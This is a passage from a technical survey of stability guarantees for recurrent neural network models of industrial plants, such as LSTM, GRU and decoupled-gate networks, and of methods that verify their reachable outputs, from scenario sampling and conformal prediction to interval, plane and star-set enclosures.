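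They also tried projection, which moves the weights back into an allowed set after every update. The set of all weights that satisfy the δISS condition is too awkwardly shaped to project onto, so they used the simpler set ‖R_g‖∞ ≤ 0.99. This guarantees ISS at every step of training and makes δISS more likely. The share of epochs in the permitted region rose above 90%, but the fit became markedly worse.

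The GRU stayed in its own permitted region most of the time with only a penalty. De Carli and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of parameters. Another reason could be that the minimal gated unit's test treats the average more loosely. Repeating the training with the sharper condition would help check this.

On the pH reactor, the unconstrained networks had the highest median fit and varied least between runs, and the penalised ones were slightly worse. This conflicts with the shrink tunnel result. The reactor comparison deserves more weight because it used 30 runs per method with shared starting values.

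The cost was larger on the Silverbox benchmark, an electronic circuit that imitates a vibrating mass on a nonlinear spring. On the full version of one standard test signal, the root-mean-square errors were:

| Network | Error in millivolts |
|---|---|
| GRU, unconstrained | 2.80 |
| Simple recurrent network, unconstrained | 4.88 |
| Minimal gated unit, trained for δISS | 6.88 |
| GRU, trained for δISS | 24.38 |

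The stable minimal gated unit has about two and a half times the error of the unconstrained GRU, though De Carli and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. The stable GRU failed to learn the system in every configuration they tried.

The infinity norm may be part of the problem. A linear system whose two-dimensional state turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by 5% at each step is stable, since both eigenvalues have absolute value 0.95. But the rows of its matrix are (0.67, −0.67) and (0.67, 0.67), so its infinity norm is 1.34, while its Euclidean norm is 0.95. Tests based on the infinity norm therefore penalise the rotation that a model of a vibrating plant needs.

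### The chaos-free network

Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, removed the main source of irregular behaviour from the architecture itself. Their chaos-free network (CFN) has no separate cell state, and its candidate depends only on the input:

f = σ(W_f u + R_f h + b_f)

i = σ(W_i u + R_i h + b_i)

g = tanh(W_g u + b_g)

h⁺ = f ∘ tanh(h) + i ∘ g

With no input and no candidate bias, the second term of h⁺ disappears. Each entry of h then shrinks independently of the others, and the network can only end up at zero. Laurent and von Brecht found that this network predicted the next word in a text about as well as LSTMs and GRUs, despite what they call its "rather dull" dynamics.

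De Carli and colleagues turned this into a proof of ISS for all weights. Each entry of f ∘ tanh(h) and of i ∘ g has magnitude below 1, so the states with entries between −2 and 2 form an invariant set. With h and u bounded, the argument of the forget gate is bounded too, and f̄ is below 1 whatever the weights are. Since |tanh(s)| ≤ |s|,

‖h⁺‖∞ ≤ f̄ ‖h‖∞ + ‖W_g‖∞ ‖u‖∞ + ‖b_g‖∞

The corresponding inequality for the LSTM has an extra term with R_g, through which h can affect its own later values. The ISS tests are meant to limit this term, which the CFN does not have. In the CFN, the effect of the initial state is at most f̄^k ‖h(0)‖∞ after k steps, and the input and bias terms add up to at most 1/(1 − f̄) times their size in one step.

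For δISS, the difference between two runs with equal inputs splits into three parts:

h₁⁺ − h₂⁺ = f₁ ∘ (tanh(h₁) − tanh(h₂)) + (f₁ − f₂) ∘ tanh(h₂) + (i₁ − i₂) ∘ g

The first part shrinks the difference. The other two arise because the runs have different gates, and they can enlarge it. De Carli and colleagues bound all three and obtain the sufficient condition

f̄ + ¼‖R_f‖∞ + ¼‖R_i‖∞ ḡ < 1

The CFNs that they trained consistently violated it. That alone settles nothing, but a small example proves that some CFNs lack δISS. Take one unit with the input gate fixed at 1/2, the forget gate σ(12h − 6) and the candidate tanh(u), and hold the input at 0.4:

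h⁺ = σ(12h − 6) tanh(h) + 0.190

h settles at 0.195 if it starts at 0.5 and at 0.901 if it starts at 0.7, with the threshold near 0.596. The unit is therefore not δISS. As in the earlier LSTM with two resting points, a large h holds the forget gate open.

### Taking the state out of the gates

De Carli and colleagues removed this mechanism by setting R_f and R_i to zero. In the resulting decoupled-gate network (DGN), the gates depend only on the layer's input, so two runs with equal inputs have equal gates. Only the first part of the difference remains:

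h₁⁺ − h₂⁺ = f ∘ (tanh(h₁) − tanh(h₂))

At every step, each entry of the difference between two states shrinks to at most f̄ times its previous size. The δISS condition reduces to f̄ < 1, which always holds, so a layer of this kind is contractive for all weights. Training therefore needs no penalty to enforce the condition and no test to verify it.

In a deeper DGN, the second layer's gates depend on the first layer's hidden state, so they may differ between two runs until the first layer has converged. The second layer then converges too, followed by each higher layer in turn. Depth therefore makes the gates depend partly on past inputs again. But no unit can influence another in its own layer or a lower one, so there are no loops between units that could sustain a difference.

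The DGN's architecture makes its gates independent of the state, a property the penalised LSTM learned in training. It also removes h from the candidate, whereas the LSTM's candidate still received h through a weight matrix of norm 0.4.

Stability for all weights does not determine how fast a network forgets. Suppose the weights and bias of the forget gate in a seven-unit CFN with one input average 1 in absolute value. The published bound doubles the weights because the layer's state and input may reach 2, so the argument of the sigmoid can be as large as 17. Then 1 − f̄ is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the ISS bound on the effect of the initial state takes 17 million steps to halve, or more than five years at one step every 10 seconds. The actual state would forget much faster, but the guarantee is of little practical use. In a DGN with weights of the same size, the argument is at most 3 and the bound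 halves in about 14 steps.

### How well the stable networks fit

The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the fit,

100 · (1 − ‖y − ŷ‖/‖y − ȳ‖)

where y is the measured output sequence, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the mean of y. A fit of 95% means that the root-mean-square error is 5% of the output's standard deviation. De Carli and colleagues trained a CFN and a DGN on the pH reactor data of Terzi and colleagues, with seven units each to match the LSTM. The parameter counts in this table follow from the equations and include the output map:

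| Network | Parameters | Fit | δISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with penalty | 260 | 96.5% | passed the weight test |
| CFN | 148 | 96.1% | not shown |
| DGN | 50 | 95.6% | for all weights |

The DGN comes close to the LSTM's accuracy with less than a fifth of the parameters, though its error is about a quarter larger (4.4% of the standard deviation compared with 3.5%). All three figures come from a single test sequence, and the LSTM's figure is the published result of an earlier training run. The minimal-gated-unit study suggests that a favourable starting point may have helped that run, so a difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence that one network is better than another.

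For the four-tank system, De Carli and colleagues trained networks with three layers of seven units 45 times, using different splits of the data. The CFN reached a mean fit of 94.03% and the DGN 92.55%, with standard deviations of about 0.2. This difference is too consistent to be due to chance. Leaving out the first 25 steps of the test raises the fits to 96.22% and 95.50% and halves the gap, so a good part of the gap arises while the networks are still recovering from a wrong initial state.

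The stable GRU of Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini scored 97.0% on the same tank system, but with different training and test data and much less measurement noise, so we can't use that score to rank it above the other two.

Bonassi and colleagues used a different formula to get the 98% they reported for their five-unit LSTM. They divided the error by ‖y‖ instead of ‖y − ȳ‖ and left out the initial transient. If they applied this formula to raw pH values with, for example, a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 98% would correspond to about 86% on the usual measure. If they applied it to outputs centred near zero, the two formulas would give nearly the same score.

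The shrink-tunnel study used another formula, which divides the error by the range of the output. For a sine wave, an error that gives a 90% fit on the usual measure gives 96.5% on this one.

### Other architectures that are stable by construction

The reactor and the four tanks are easy tests for the DGN, because neither plant oscillates when left alone. Under a constant input, each step multiplies a small deviation in a DGN unit by the forget gate and the slope of tanh, whose product is between 0 and 1. Units in the same layer don't affect each other, and each layer affects only the layers above it. The eigenvalues at the resting point are therefore all real and between 0 and 1. A weight bouncing on a spring has complex eigenvalues, and a DGN can only approximate its oscillation by adding up many decaying terms. The published tests don't include such a plant, and the Silverbox would be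 an obvious one to try.

A linear state-space layer avoids the limitation. It follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu and passes its output through a nonlinear function to the next layer. If A is diagonal with complex entries, the designer can write each entry as e^(−s) · e^(iθ) and compute s from a free parameter using a formula that is always positive. A then stays Schur stable whatever value training gives the free parameter. The difference between two runs with equal inputs obeys δx⁺ = A δx exactly, so the layer is δISS, and the angle θ lets it oscillate. In this basic form, A is fixed after training, whereas the forget gate of a DGN can respond to the input.

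The same method works for an ordinary recurrent network, x⁺ = tanh(Wu + Rx + b). Training can choose any matrix M, from which R is computed as R = 0.99 · M/max(1, ‖M‖). The norm of R never exceeds 0.99, so the network is contractive for every M. Recurrent equilibrium networks use more general formulas of this type, which guarantee contraction in a weighted norm that training can adapt. Each formula is specific to its architecture. The Lur'e-Postnikov paper points out, for instance, that a δISS condition for one class of contracting networks covers neither the GRU nor the LSTM.

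### The price in long memory

If each step with the same input shrinks the distance between two runs by a factor κ < 1, then inputs from long ago hardly matter. Two runs that received the same last k inputs differ by at most κ^k times the diameter of the invariant set, whatever their earlier inputs were. For large enough k, a feed-forward network that receives those k inputs directly could therefore produce nearly the same output as the recurrent network.

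In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt proved that feed-forward networks can approximate stable recurrent networks, both in their predictions and in their training by gradient descent. A recurrent network that no feed-forward network can approximate must therefore be unstable by their definition. Their stable networks also performed well in experiments, and they used this finding and the theorem to explain why engineers can so often replace recurrent networks with feed-forward ones. Many tasks apparently need less memory than an unstable network could provide.

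Classifying images pixel by pixel is a harder test. The network receives one pixel per step and classifies the image after the last one. In a 28 × 28 image, the first pixel is then 784 steps back. At the penalised reactor LSTM's rate of κ = 0.951, that pixel's influence would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Keeping 1% of it requires a κ of about 0.994, which is still below 1.

*Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023), a work mainly about digital psychiatry, includes experiments on three such tasks with networks built from smaller stable networks. These networks achieved the best results among provably stable recurrent networks at the time and were competitive with a wider range of methods. A stable network can therefore retain information for several hundred steps if it forgets slowly enough.

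In the LSTM's δISS test, slower forgetting tightens the limit on R_f. A DGN has no R_f, so its forget gates can stay at 0.994 or higher without making the proof's conditions harder to meet. However, its tanh still limits how long it can hold large values. Even with the forget gate fully open, a stored value of 1 fades as it does without input in the earlier example x⁺ = tanh(x + u). Small values last much longer. A value of 0.01 would lose only about 3% in 1,000 steps, and the output map can amplify what remains.

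Slow forgetting also lengthens recovery from bad inputs. A network that retains a useful input for 784 steps will also hold a false sensor reading for that long, unless its gates have been trained to treat the two differently.

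## Estimating the reachable outputs from random simulations

A stable network can still predict outputs that are physically impossible or dangerous. Training data cover only part of a plant's behaviour, and a network that fits them well may produce nonsense for other inputs. Bonassi and colleagues therefore add a safety verification step after training. The engineer defines a safe set of acceptable outputs, then shows that it contains the network's reachable set, which is every output the network can produce. For a tank three metres tall, the safe set might be all levels from 0 to 2.8 metres, so a network whose reachable levels run from 0.4 to 2.5 metres would pass, while one that can reach 2.9 metres would fail.

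Finding the reachable set is the difficult part. Methods for feed-forward networks existed in 2019, but Bonassi and colleagues considered the problem open for recurrent ones. Any practical method has to approximate. The bound that comes with ISS overestimates the set, so an engineer who relies on it may reject a safe network. Random simulation underestimates the set, so the engineer may approve an unsafe network.

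### The bound that ISS supplies

Bonassi and colleagues do not use the output bound that follows from ISS because it may be too conservative, and they leave tightening it to future work. The earlier comparison with the invariant set, for the reactor network of Terzi and colleagues, used the size of the whole state, but safety verification depends only on the output.

The output depends only on h, so a bound on h is enough. In the matrix test for ISS, once the effect of the initial state has faded,

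‖h‖ ≤ ō ī (‖W_g‖ · max ‖u‖ + ‖b_g‖) / (1 − s)

where s is the number that the test requires to be below 1. For the reactor network, 1 − s is 0.056, and the bound becomes

‖h‖ ≤ 5.6 · (‖W_g‖ · max ‖u‖ + ‖b_g‖)

The invariant set limits each of the seven entries of h to 0.60, so it limits ‖h‖ to 0.60 · √7, or about 1.6. The ISS bound is looser than this once the expression in brackets exceeds about 0.29. Once it exceeds 0.47, the ISS bound is even looser than √7, or 2.65, which holds for every seven-unit LSTM whatever its weights. At full-size inputs the expression is at least about 0.6, as noted earlier, which makes the ISS bound at least about 3.4. (The published figures are rounded, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower.)

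The bound is loose because the proof replaces tanh(s) with s, which is accurate for small signals but far off for large ones. In the one-unit example with w = r = 1, the same formula gives |h| ≤ max |u|. For inputs up to 0.1, the bound of 0.1 is close to 0.095, the largest value h can approach. For inputs up to 1, the bound is 1 but the true limit is 0.352. In the reactor network, dividing by 0.056 then multiplies every overestimate by about 18.

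### A radius from random runs

Bonassi and colleagues estimate the reachable set by simulation instead. They look for the smallest ball around zero that contains every output the network can produce within a given number of steps, for any initial state in a chosen set and any input sequence in a chosen class. The radius must satisfy infinitely many constraints, one for each combination of initial state and input sequence. The scenario approach replaces these constraints with a finite random sample of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) present it as a general tool for such problems in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*.

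To estimate a single radius ρ, the engineer assigns probabilities to the initial states and input sequences, draws N independent pairs, simulates the network on each, and records the largest output norm of each run. The estimate is the largest of these N numbers. The engineer needs only a way to draw from the probabilities, not a formula for them, so recorded inputs from the plant would also work if they are independent.

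The guarantee has two layers of probability. With confidence 1 − β, the sample is good enough that a fresh run exceeds ρ with probability at most ε. To see why, let q be the smallest radius that a fresh run exceeds with probability at most ε. The estimate ρ can fail only if it is smaller than q, and for this to happen all N runs must have stayed below q. A single run stays below q with probability at most 1 − ε. Since the runs are independent, the probability of failure is at most

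(1 − ε)^N

and the engineer needs an N that makes this no larger than β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this N is 1,375.

Bonassi and colleagues use a more general formula,

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of quantities to be optimised. Here d is 1, and the formula gives 2,964 runs. According to *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, closed formulas of this kind may be conservative, and the exact minimum is easy to find numerically. The sharper count rests on a result by Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, which reduces to (1 − ε)^N when d is 1. The two counts compare as follows:

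| ε | β | Published formula | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10⁻⁶ | 593 | 270 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 2,964 | 1,375 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 4,345 | 2,062 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 29,632 | 13,809 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra runs because the required number depends on β only through its logarithm. Making β a thousand times smaller takes 50% more runs, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The extra runs in the published count still tighten the guarantee. With 2,964 runs and the same β, the direct argument gives a bound of 0.47% on the violation probability instead of 1%.

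A ball around zero fits many safe sets poorly. For one output, the ball is an interval with equal limits on both sides, but a pH limit may be closer on the acid side. An interval with separate upper and lower limits has d = 2, and the exact result then requires about 1,660 runs.

### The test on the pH reactor

Bonassi and colleagues tried the method on the five-unit LSTM they had trained under their ISS constraints. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, or 20,000 seconds. The input was a random staircase, with levels drawn uniformly between −ρ_u and ρ_u and each held for 300 to 2,000 seconds. The entries of c and h started at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. For each of ten input limits ρ_u, from 0.1 to 1, they computed a radius from 2,964 runs, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. They then did the same for the simulated plant on which they had trained the network.

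The radii of the network and the plant were close, and Bonassi and colleagues conclude that the network operates in almost the same region as the plant, a ball of radius about 1 on the normalised output scale.

This is a useful plausibility check, but it does not verify safety because they never specify a safe set. An engineer would have to set safe limits, such as a pH between 6 and 9, convert them to the normalised scale and compare them with the radius. If the plant itself can leave the safe range, a network whose outputs cover the same region should fail the verification.

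Matching radii are also weak evidence that the network is accurate. A network that predicted the exact negative of the plant's output would have the same radius and be wrong almost all the time. The radius of about 1 is less informative than it looks because the data were normalised by the largest deviation from the mean, which puts the plant's recorded outputs between −1 and 1. The 98% fit reported earlier is better evidence of accuracy.

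### What can happen in the remaining one percent

The guarantee limits how often a run exceeds the radius but not by how much. In the one-unit example with w = r = 1, suppose every run starts from zero and holds a constant input, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The largest |h| in a run then depends only on the size of the input. It is about 0.351 for an input of 0.99 and 0.352 for an input of 1, so the most extreme 1% of runs exceed the largest value among the other 99% by less than 0.001.

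In other networks, a rare input can push the output well beyond the estimated radius. An example is the earlier unit whose forget gate opens as h grows. Pulses of up to five steps never raise h above 0.358, but a six-step pulse moves the unit permanently to a second resting point, where h is 0.50. Suppose that every run contains one pulse, which lasts six steps in one run out of 10,000 and at most five in all others. Then there is an 87% probability that 1,375 random runs include no six-step pulse, in which case the estimated radius is at most 0.358. The guarantee holds, since far fewer than 1% of runs exceed this radius. But anyone who keeps the valve open for six steps, by mistake or on purpose, permanently pushes the output 40% beyond it.

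An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so the 1% doesn't limit how often hostile inputs occur. The same problem arises if a controller chooses inputs by optimising over the network's predictions, since it may select inputs that random sampling rarely produces.

Bonassi and colleagues require the sampled inputs to match how operators run the plant. In their test, each input level lasted at least 30 time steps, about as long as the reactor takes to respond to a step change, so the runs consist mostly of nearly settled responses. A controller that moves the valve every ten seconds produces quite different input sequences, and the computed radius doesn't apply to them. One remedy is to simulate the network with its controller and draw the set-points and disturbances at random, so that the controller generates the inputs.

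### Testing a set on fresh runs

If the safe set is known beforehand, the engineer can simulate 1,375 random runs and check that all of them stay in it, without estimating the reachable set. By the same argument as before, a network that leaves the safe set in more than 1% of runs passes this check with a probability of at most one in a million. Estimating a radius, however, also shows how much room is left between the outputs and the edge of the safe set.

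This check is a case of the holdout method, which evaluates a set on data not used to choose it. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for reachable sets of any shape. The engineer fits a set to some of the runs, counts how many of M fresh runs leave it, and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the violation probability. If no run leaves the set, the limit is at most ln(1/β)/M. If some do, the limit is higher but still valid, whereas our largest-norm estimate would have to grow to include every outlier.

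They compared the holdout method with a scenario method for irregularly shaped sets, which has to solve the fitting problem again with each sample removed in turn. Both methods used 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹. For the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a chaotic system, the holdout method certified a violation probability of at most 1.8% in 10 to 15 seconds, while the scenario method certified 3.5% in 22 minutes. For a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, the holdout method with the best split of the data certified 1.9% in under a minute, while the scenario method certified 5.1% in five and a half hours. The scenario method needs no repeated fitting when the set is described by a single radius, as in the reactor test, so the time saving would not carry over to that test.

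### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a related way to attach a probability to a set. Each calibration run gets a score, such as the largest output norm in the run, and a high quantile of these scores becomes the threshold for future runs. A whole run has to count as one sample, because the method requires independent samples (or at least samples whose order doesn't matter), and the 2,000 steps within a run depend on each other.

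The usual guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn, so the small number of runs it requires is misleading. For a violation probability of 1%, 99 runs are enough, and the threshold is again the largest score. But there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the particular threshold the engineer gets has a violation probability above 1%. The 1,375 runs of the scenario method reduce this chance to one in a million.

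*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares versions of the methods that all have both layers of probability. With matching parameters, conformal prediction and a scenario method that discards the most extreme samples keep the same samples and return the same set. On the Duffing oscillator, with 1,500 test samples, the holdout method was slightly tighter than conformal prediction, with an average violation limit of 2.26% compared with 2.80%. The gap arises because Dietrich et al. set the conformal threshold from the observed number of violations, so the conformal bound must hold for every possible number at once.

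They also found that conformal prediction needed 72,347 samples to keep coverage within half a percentage point of 95%, again with β = 10⁻⁹. With 1,047 samples, its coverage could be off by five points, while the scenario method could still certify 95%. They therefore favour the scenario and holdout methods for reachable sets. For safety purposes, however, the larger number overstates conformal prediction's disadvantage, because it is the number needed to limit the coverage error in both directions. An engineer who worries about unsafe outputs doesn't mind if the set covers more runs than promised.

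### Searching for extreme outputs

The network can produce every simulated output, so the estimated radius can never exceed the true one, as long as the sampled runs belong to the admissible class. A single run that leaves the safe set proves that the network fails, so it is useful to look for bad runs deliberately, though some doubt remains however many runs stay inside. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) proposed adversarial sampling, which uses the end states found so far to choose new samples likely to lie further out. These samples are no longer independent, so they don't count towards the 1,375 runs, but an engineer can use random runs for the probability and adversarial ones to look for counterexamples.

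Adversarial sampling helps less in high dimensions than one might hope. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many samples it takes for every point of the reachable set to lie within a distance r of the estimate. This requirement also covers regions of small probability that lie far from the rest, such as the upper resting point in the unit with the opening forget gate. For n state variables, a time horizon T and dynamics with Lipschitz constant L, they found that the number grows like

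(e^(LT)/r)^n

up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method based on independent samples can do better in the worst case.

In their experiments with simulated robot arms, the error shrank more slowly the more joints the arm had. From the slopes that they report, one can work out how many times more samples it takes to halve the error:

| State dimension | Random sampling | Adversarial sampling |
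|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

Adversarial sampling was better in both cases, but it needed much more computation as the dimension rose. Their theory covers systems without external inputs, including plants with a fixed controller. Liu and colleagues point out that, for a network with free inputs, the chance of finding an important region also depends on how one samples the control signals.

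### What stability adds to sampling

The derivation of (1 − ε)^N assumes only that the runs are independent, so it also applies to a chaotic LSTM and to the one-bit memory, neither of which is ISS. As shown earlier, an LSTM's reachable outputs are bounded even without ISS. A network that isn't ISS can therefore pass the scenario check, and being ISS doesn't make a pass more credible.

Incremental ISS (δISS) is more useful because it lets an engineer extend the result to runs outside the sample. Bonassi and colleagues started all their runs near zero, and under a persistent input only δISS guarantees that the effect of this choice fades. The seven-unit reactor network is δISS. For any two initial states in its invariant set, the earlier bound on the distance between runs with equal inputs falls below 0.001 after 200 steps. A radius computed from runs that start near zero therefore holds for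 all these initial states from step 200 on, with an added margin of 0.001 · ‖C‖.

The same reasoning applies to a year of operation if the engineer divides it into about 1,750 overlapping windows of 2,000 steps and disregards the first 200 steps of each. If the inputs in every window follow the sampled distribution, each window has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the radius plus margin. Up to 17 windows a year could still exceed it on average, so a plant that runs continuously needs an ε much smaller than 1%.

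One could also try to use stability to remove the probability altogether. In a δISS network, similar inputs lead to similar outputs, so each simulated run also says something about its neighbours. With enough runs, the neighbourhoods would cover all admissible inputs, and a suitable margin would turn the estimate into a certain bound. Dietrich and colleagues examined this idea in their 2025 paper for functions with a known Lipschitz constant L, and found that the cost is prohibitive in high dimensions. If such a function exceeds its limit on only a fraction ε of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, it can still exceed it by as much as

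L · ε^(1/d)

For ε = 0.01, this is 0.1L in two dimensions and 0.63L in ten, the number of entries in the five-unit LSTM's initial state. In ten dimensions, shrinking a ball to 63% of its radius leaves only 1% of its volume, so random samples can miss a large region.

The input sequence adds many more dimensions. In the reactor network, the bound on the influence of the past takes 92 steps to fall to one hundredth. If the input can change at every step, covering all sequences of that length to within 0.1 takes 10⁹² runs. Dietrich and colleagues add that an engineer who knows the Lipschitz constants can often compute an enclosure of the reachable set without random sampling.

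## Enclosing the reachable outputs for every admissible input

An enclosure is a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce. If the enclosure lies inside the safe set, no admissible input, however rare or adversarial, can make the output unsafe. Random simulation can't establish this. If the enclosure extends beyond the safe set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the unsafe outputs in the enclosure.

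The invariant set from the gate bounds is an enclosure, though often a coarse one. To get a tighter one, we can start from the set of possible initial states and propagate it through the network one operation at a time, replacing any complicated shape with a simpler one that contains it. Each layer of a feed-forward network adds some excess once, but a recurrent network puts the oversized set back into the same equations at the next step, so the excess can compound over time.

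### How a box loses track of a stable unit

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable its own interval. Take the one-unit example with zero input and r = −4, a value for which the state decays to zero, as shown earlier. Let h start at zero and c anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If |c| ≤ C and |h| ≤ H, interval arithmetic gives the next limits as

C⁺ = C/2 + (1/2) tanh(4H)

H⁺ = (1/2) tanh(C⁺)

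These are the equations of the unit with r = +4, the one-bit memory. The box therefore grows just as that unit's state does:

| Step | Largest true ∣c∣ | Interval bound on ∣c∣ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.0000001 | 0.89 |

The box treats c and h as independent. In the real unit, h equals (1/2)tanh(c) after the first step, so the two have the same sign and the feedback is stabilising. But the box also contains the corner where c is positive and h is negative, and there the candidate pushes c up. While the box is small, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. This is also the value of s in the matrix test for r = −4, and both calculations ignore the sign of r.

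More precise arithmetic would not help, because no smaller box centred on zero is invariant, except the point zero itself. We need a shape that preserves the relation between c and h. If |c| ≤ 1 and h = (1/2)tanh(c), the candidate's contribution to c⁺ depends only on c and lies between −c/2 − 0.121 and −c/2 + 0.121. Adding the c/2 kept by the forget gate cancels the −c/2 term, so |c⁺| ≤ 0.121, whereas interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.955 for the same step.

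### Unrolling over a fixed horizon

For a limited number of steps T, we can copy the network T times and feed each copy's state into the next. This gives a feed-forward network with T inputs, which existing verification tools can analyze. These tools can be exact for ReLU units, which return max(0, s), because each unit is linear on either side of zero. But if s can be positive for some admissible inputs and negative for others, the tool may have to check both cases, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of units.

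Unrolling a network over T steps multiplies its number of units by T. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) tried an unrolling tool on a small ReLU network with a horizon of 180 steps, and it had not finished after 24 hours. Exact tools of this kind don't cover LSTMs, because sigmoid and tanh are not piecewise linear.

### Planes above and below the gate products

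An LSTM contains two kinds of product that are hard to enclose: σ(v)·z, where a gate scales the cell state, and σ(v)·tanh(z), where a gate scales a candidate or the squashed cell state. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, enclosed each product between two planes,

α_L v + β_L z + γ_L ≤ σ(v) tanh(z) ≤ α_U v + β_U z + γ_U

which must hold over the ranges that v and z can take. To bound an output from above, they start at the output map and work backwards. Each h with a positive weight gets its upper plane and each h with a negative weight its lower plane. They repeat this through every gate and time step until only the inputs remain. The output is then below a linear function of the whole input sequence, whose maximum is easy to compute.

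They used these bounds to measure the robustness of classifiers. The network reads an image of a handwritten digit in several frames, one per time step, and a binary search finds the largest change to the pixels for which the bounds still guarantee the right digit. For comparison, they searched for an actual attack that changes the answer. The smallest harmful change lies between the two figures. For LSTMs with 32 units, the averages were:

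| Frames | Certified change | Change in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The gap more than doubles between 4 and 14 frames, as expected if the excess builds up over time. The computation was also slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 images with 4 frames and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors. Ko and colleagues derived bounds for GRUs as well, but their digit experiments used only LSTMs and simple recurrent networks.

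Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) found better planes faster in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They sampled 100 points on the curved surface and used linear programming to fit the closest plane that stays below all of them. This plane could still rise above the surface between the samples, so they calculated the largest gap exactly and lowered the plane by that amount.

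Choosing the closest plane for each product doesn't always give the tightest bound for the whole network. Ryou and colleagues therefore compute five candidate planes per bound and adjust their mixture by gradient descent to make the final bound as tight as possible. In a small demonstration, they try to prove that one output of an LSTM cell always exceeds another. The closest planes guarantee only that the difference is above −0.11, but the optimised mixture raises this bound to 0.01, which completes the proof.

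On a seven-frame LSTM with 32 units, the optimised version took 348 seconds per image, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN. With changes of up to 0.01 in every frame, the optimised version certified 91% of the images for four frames and 63% for seven. Widening the four-frame network from 32 to 128 units raised the share to 95%, so sequence length was a greater obstacle than network size. The largest network tested had four layers of 256 units and classified human movements from at most six seconds of sensor data, divided into half-second windows. Certification also covered speech classifiers, including one with two 32-unit layers and recordings of about 15 frames.

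Later work has mainly tightened the shapes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes Cert-RNN, which uses zonotopes, sets made up of a centre plus fixed vectors with weights between −1 and 1. Its bounds were tighter than POPQORN's, and it ran at least 19 times faster. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) replaces the usual enclosures with truncated prisms. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits intervals at zero, because tanh bends in only one direction on each side and straight lines fit it more closely there. Each split multiplies the number of cases, so the method splits only at the time steps that matter most for the result. It produced more successful proofs and larger certified margins on image benchmarks, but took more computing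 time.

These experiments test whether small changes to one given input sequence can alter the answer. Safety verification of a plant model has to cover every sequence within the input limits, which is much harder for methods based on lines and planes. Over the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, two parallel lines can enclose tanh to within about ±0.00008. From −1 to 1, the tightest they can get is about ±0.055, over 600 times as wide. Good results for changes of 0.01 are therefore little evidence of how well these methods work over the full range. Cutting the range into smaller pieces helps, but ten pieces per step give 10¹⁴ combinations after 14 steps.

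### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

A star set describes states as

x = x₀ + a₁v₁ + … + a_m v_m

with a centre x₀, fixed vectors v₁ to v_m, and constraints on the coefficients a₁ to a_m. The entries for c and h can share the same coefficients, which preserves the link that a box loses. A linear map changes only the centre and the vectors. Cutting the set with a plane only adds a constraint. For polyhedra, both operations are harder, and *NNV* (2020), which introduces a verification tool of the same name, therefore reports that star sets are much faster.

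When a ReLU unit's input can be either positive or negative within a star, the exact method splits the star in two and propagates both parts, so the number of stars can double with each such unit. The approximate method keeps one star and adds a new coefficient with constraints that enclose the unit's graph. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues extended star sets to recurrent networks in 2023, and *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applied them to LSTMs that classify sounds.

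For LSTMs, every such result is an approximation, because no finite number of flat pieces can exactly reproduce the curved gate products. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (2025) notes that star sets are exact for recurrent networks with only ReLU units, and that a sparse version now handles LSTMs. The paper encloses an LSTM's graph, the set of all its input-output pairs, in a hybrid zonotope, which is a zonotope with linear constraints and some weights that can only be −1 or 1. With b such weights, a single hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2^b separate pieces.

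*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for ReLU networks that model a plant together with its controller. The method avoids unrolling and can be exact. To save computing time, the user can limit the number of binary weights, and the method then replaces the exact graph of some units with a triangle that contains it. For a unit whose argument ranges from −0.1 to 1, the triangle has an area of 0.05; from −1 to 1, it has an area of 0.5. Ranking the units by this area shows where the replacement loosens the enclosure least. Zhang and Xu also compute backward reachable sets, which contain the initial states from which the system ends up in a target set. If the target is the unsafe region, the backward sets show an engineer which initial states to avoid.

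### Invariants instead of copies

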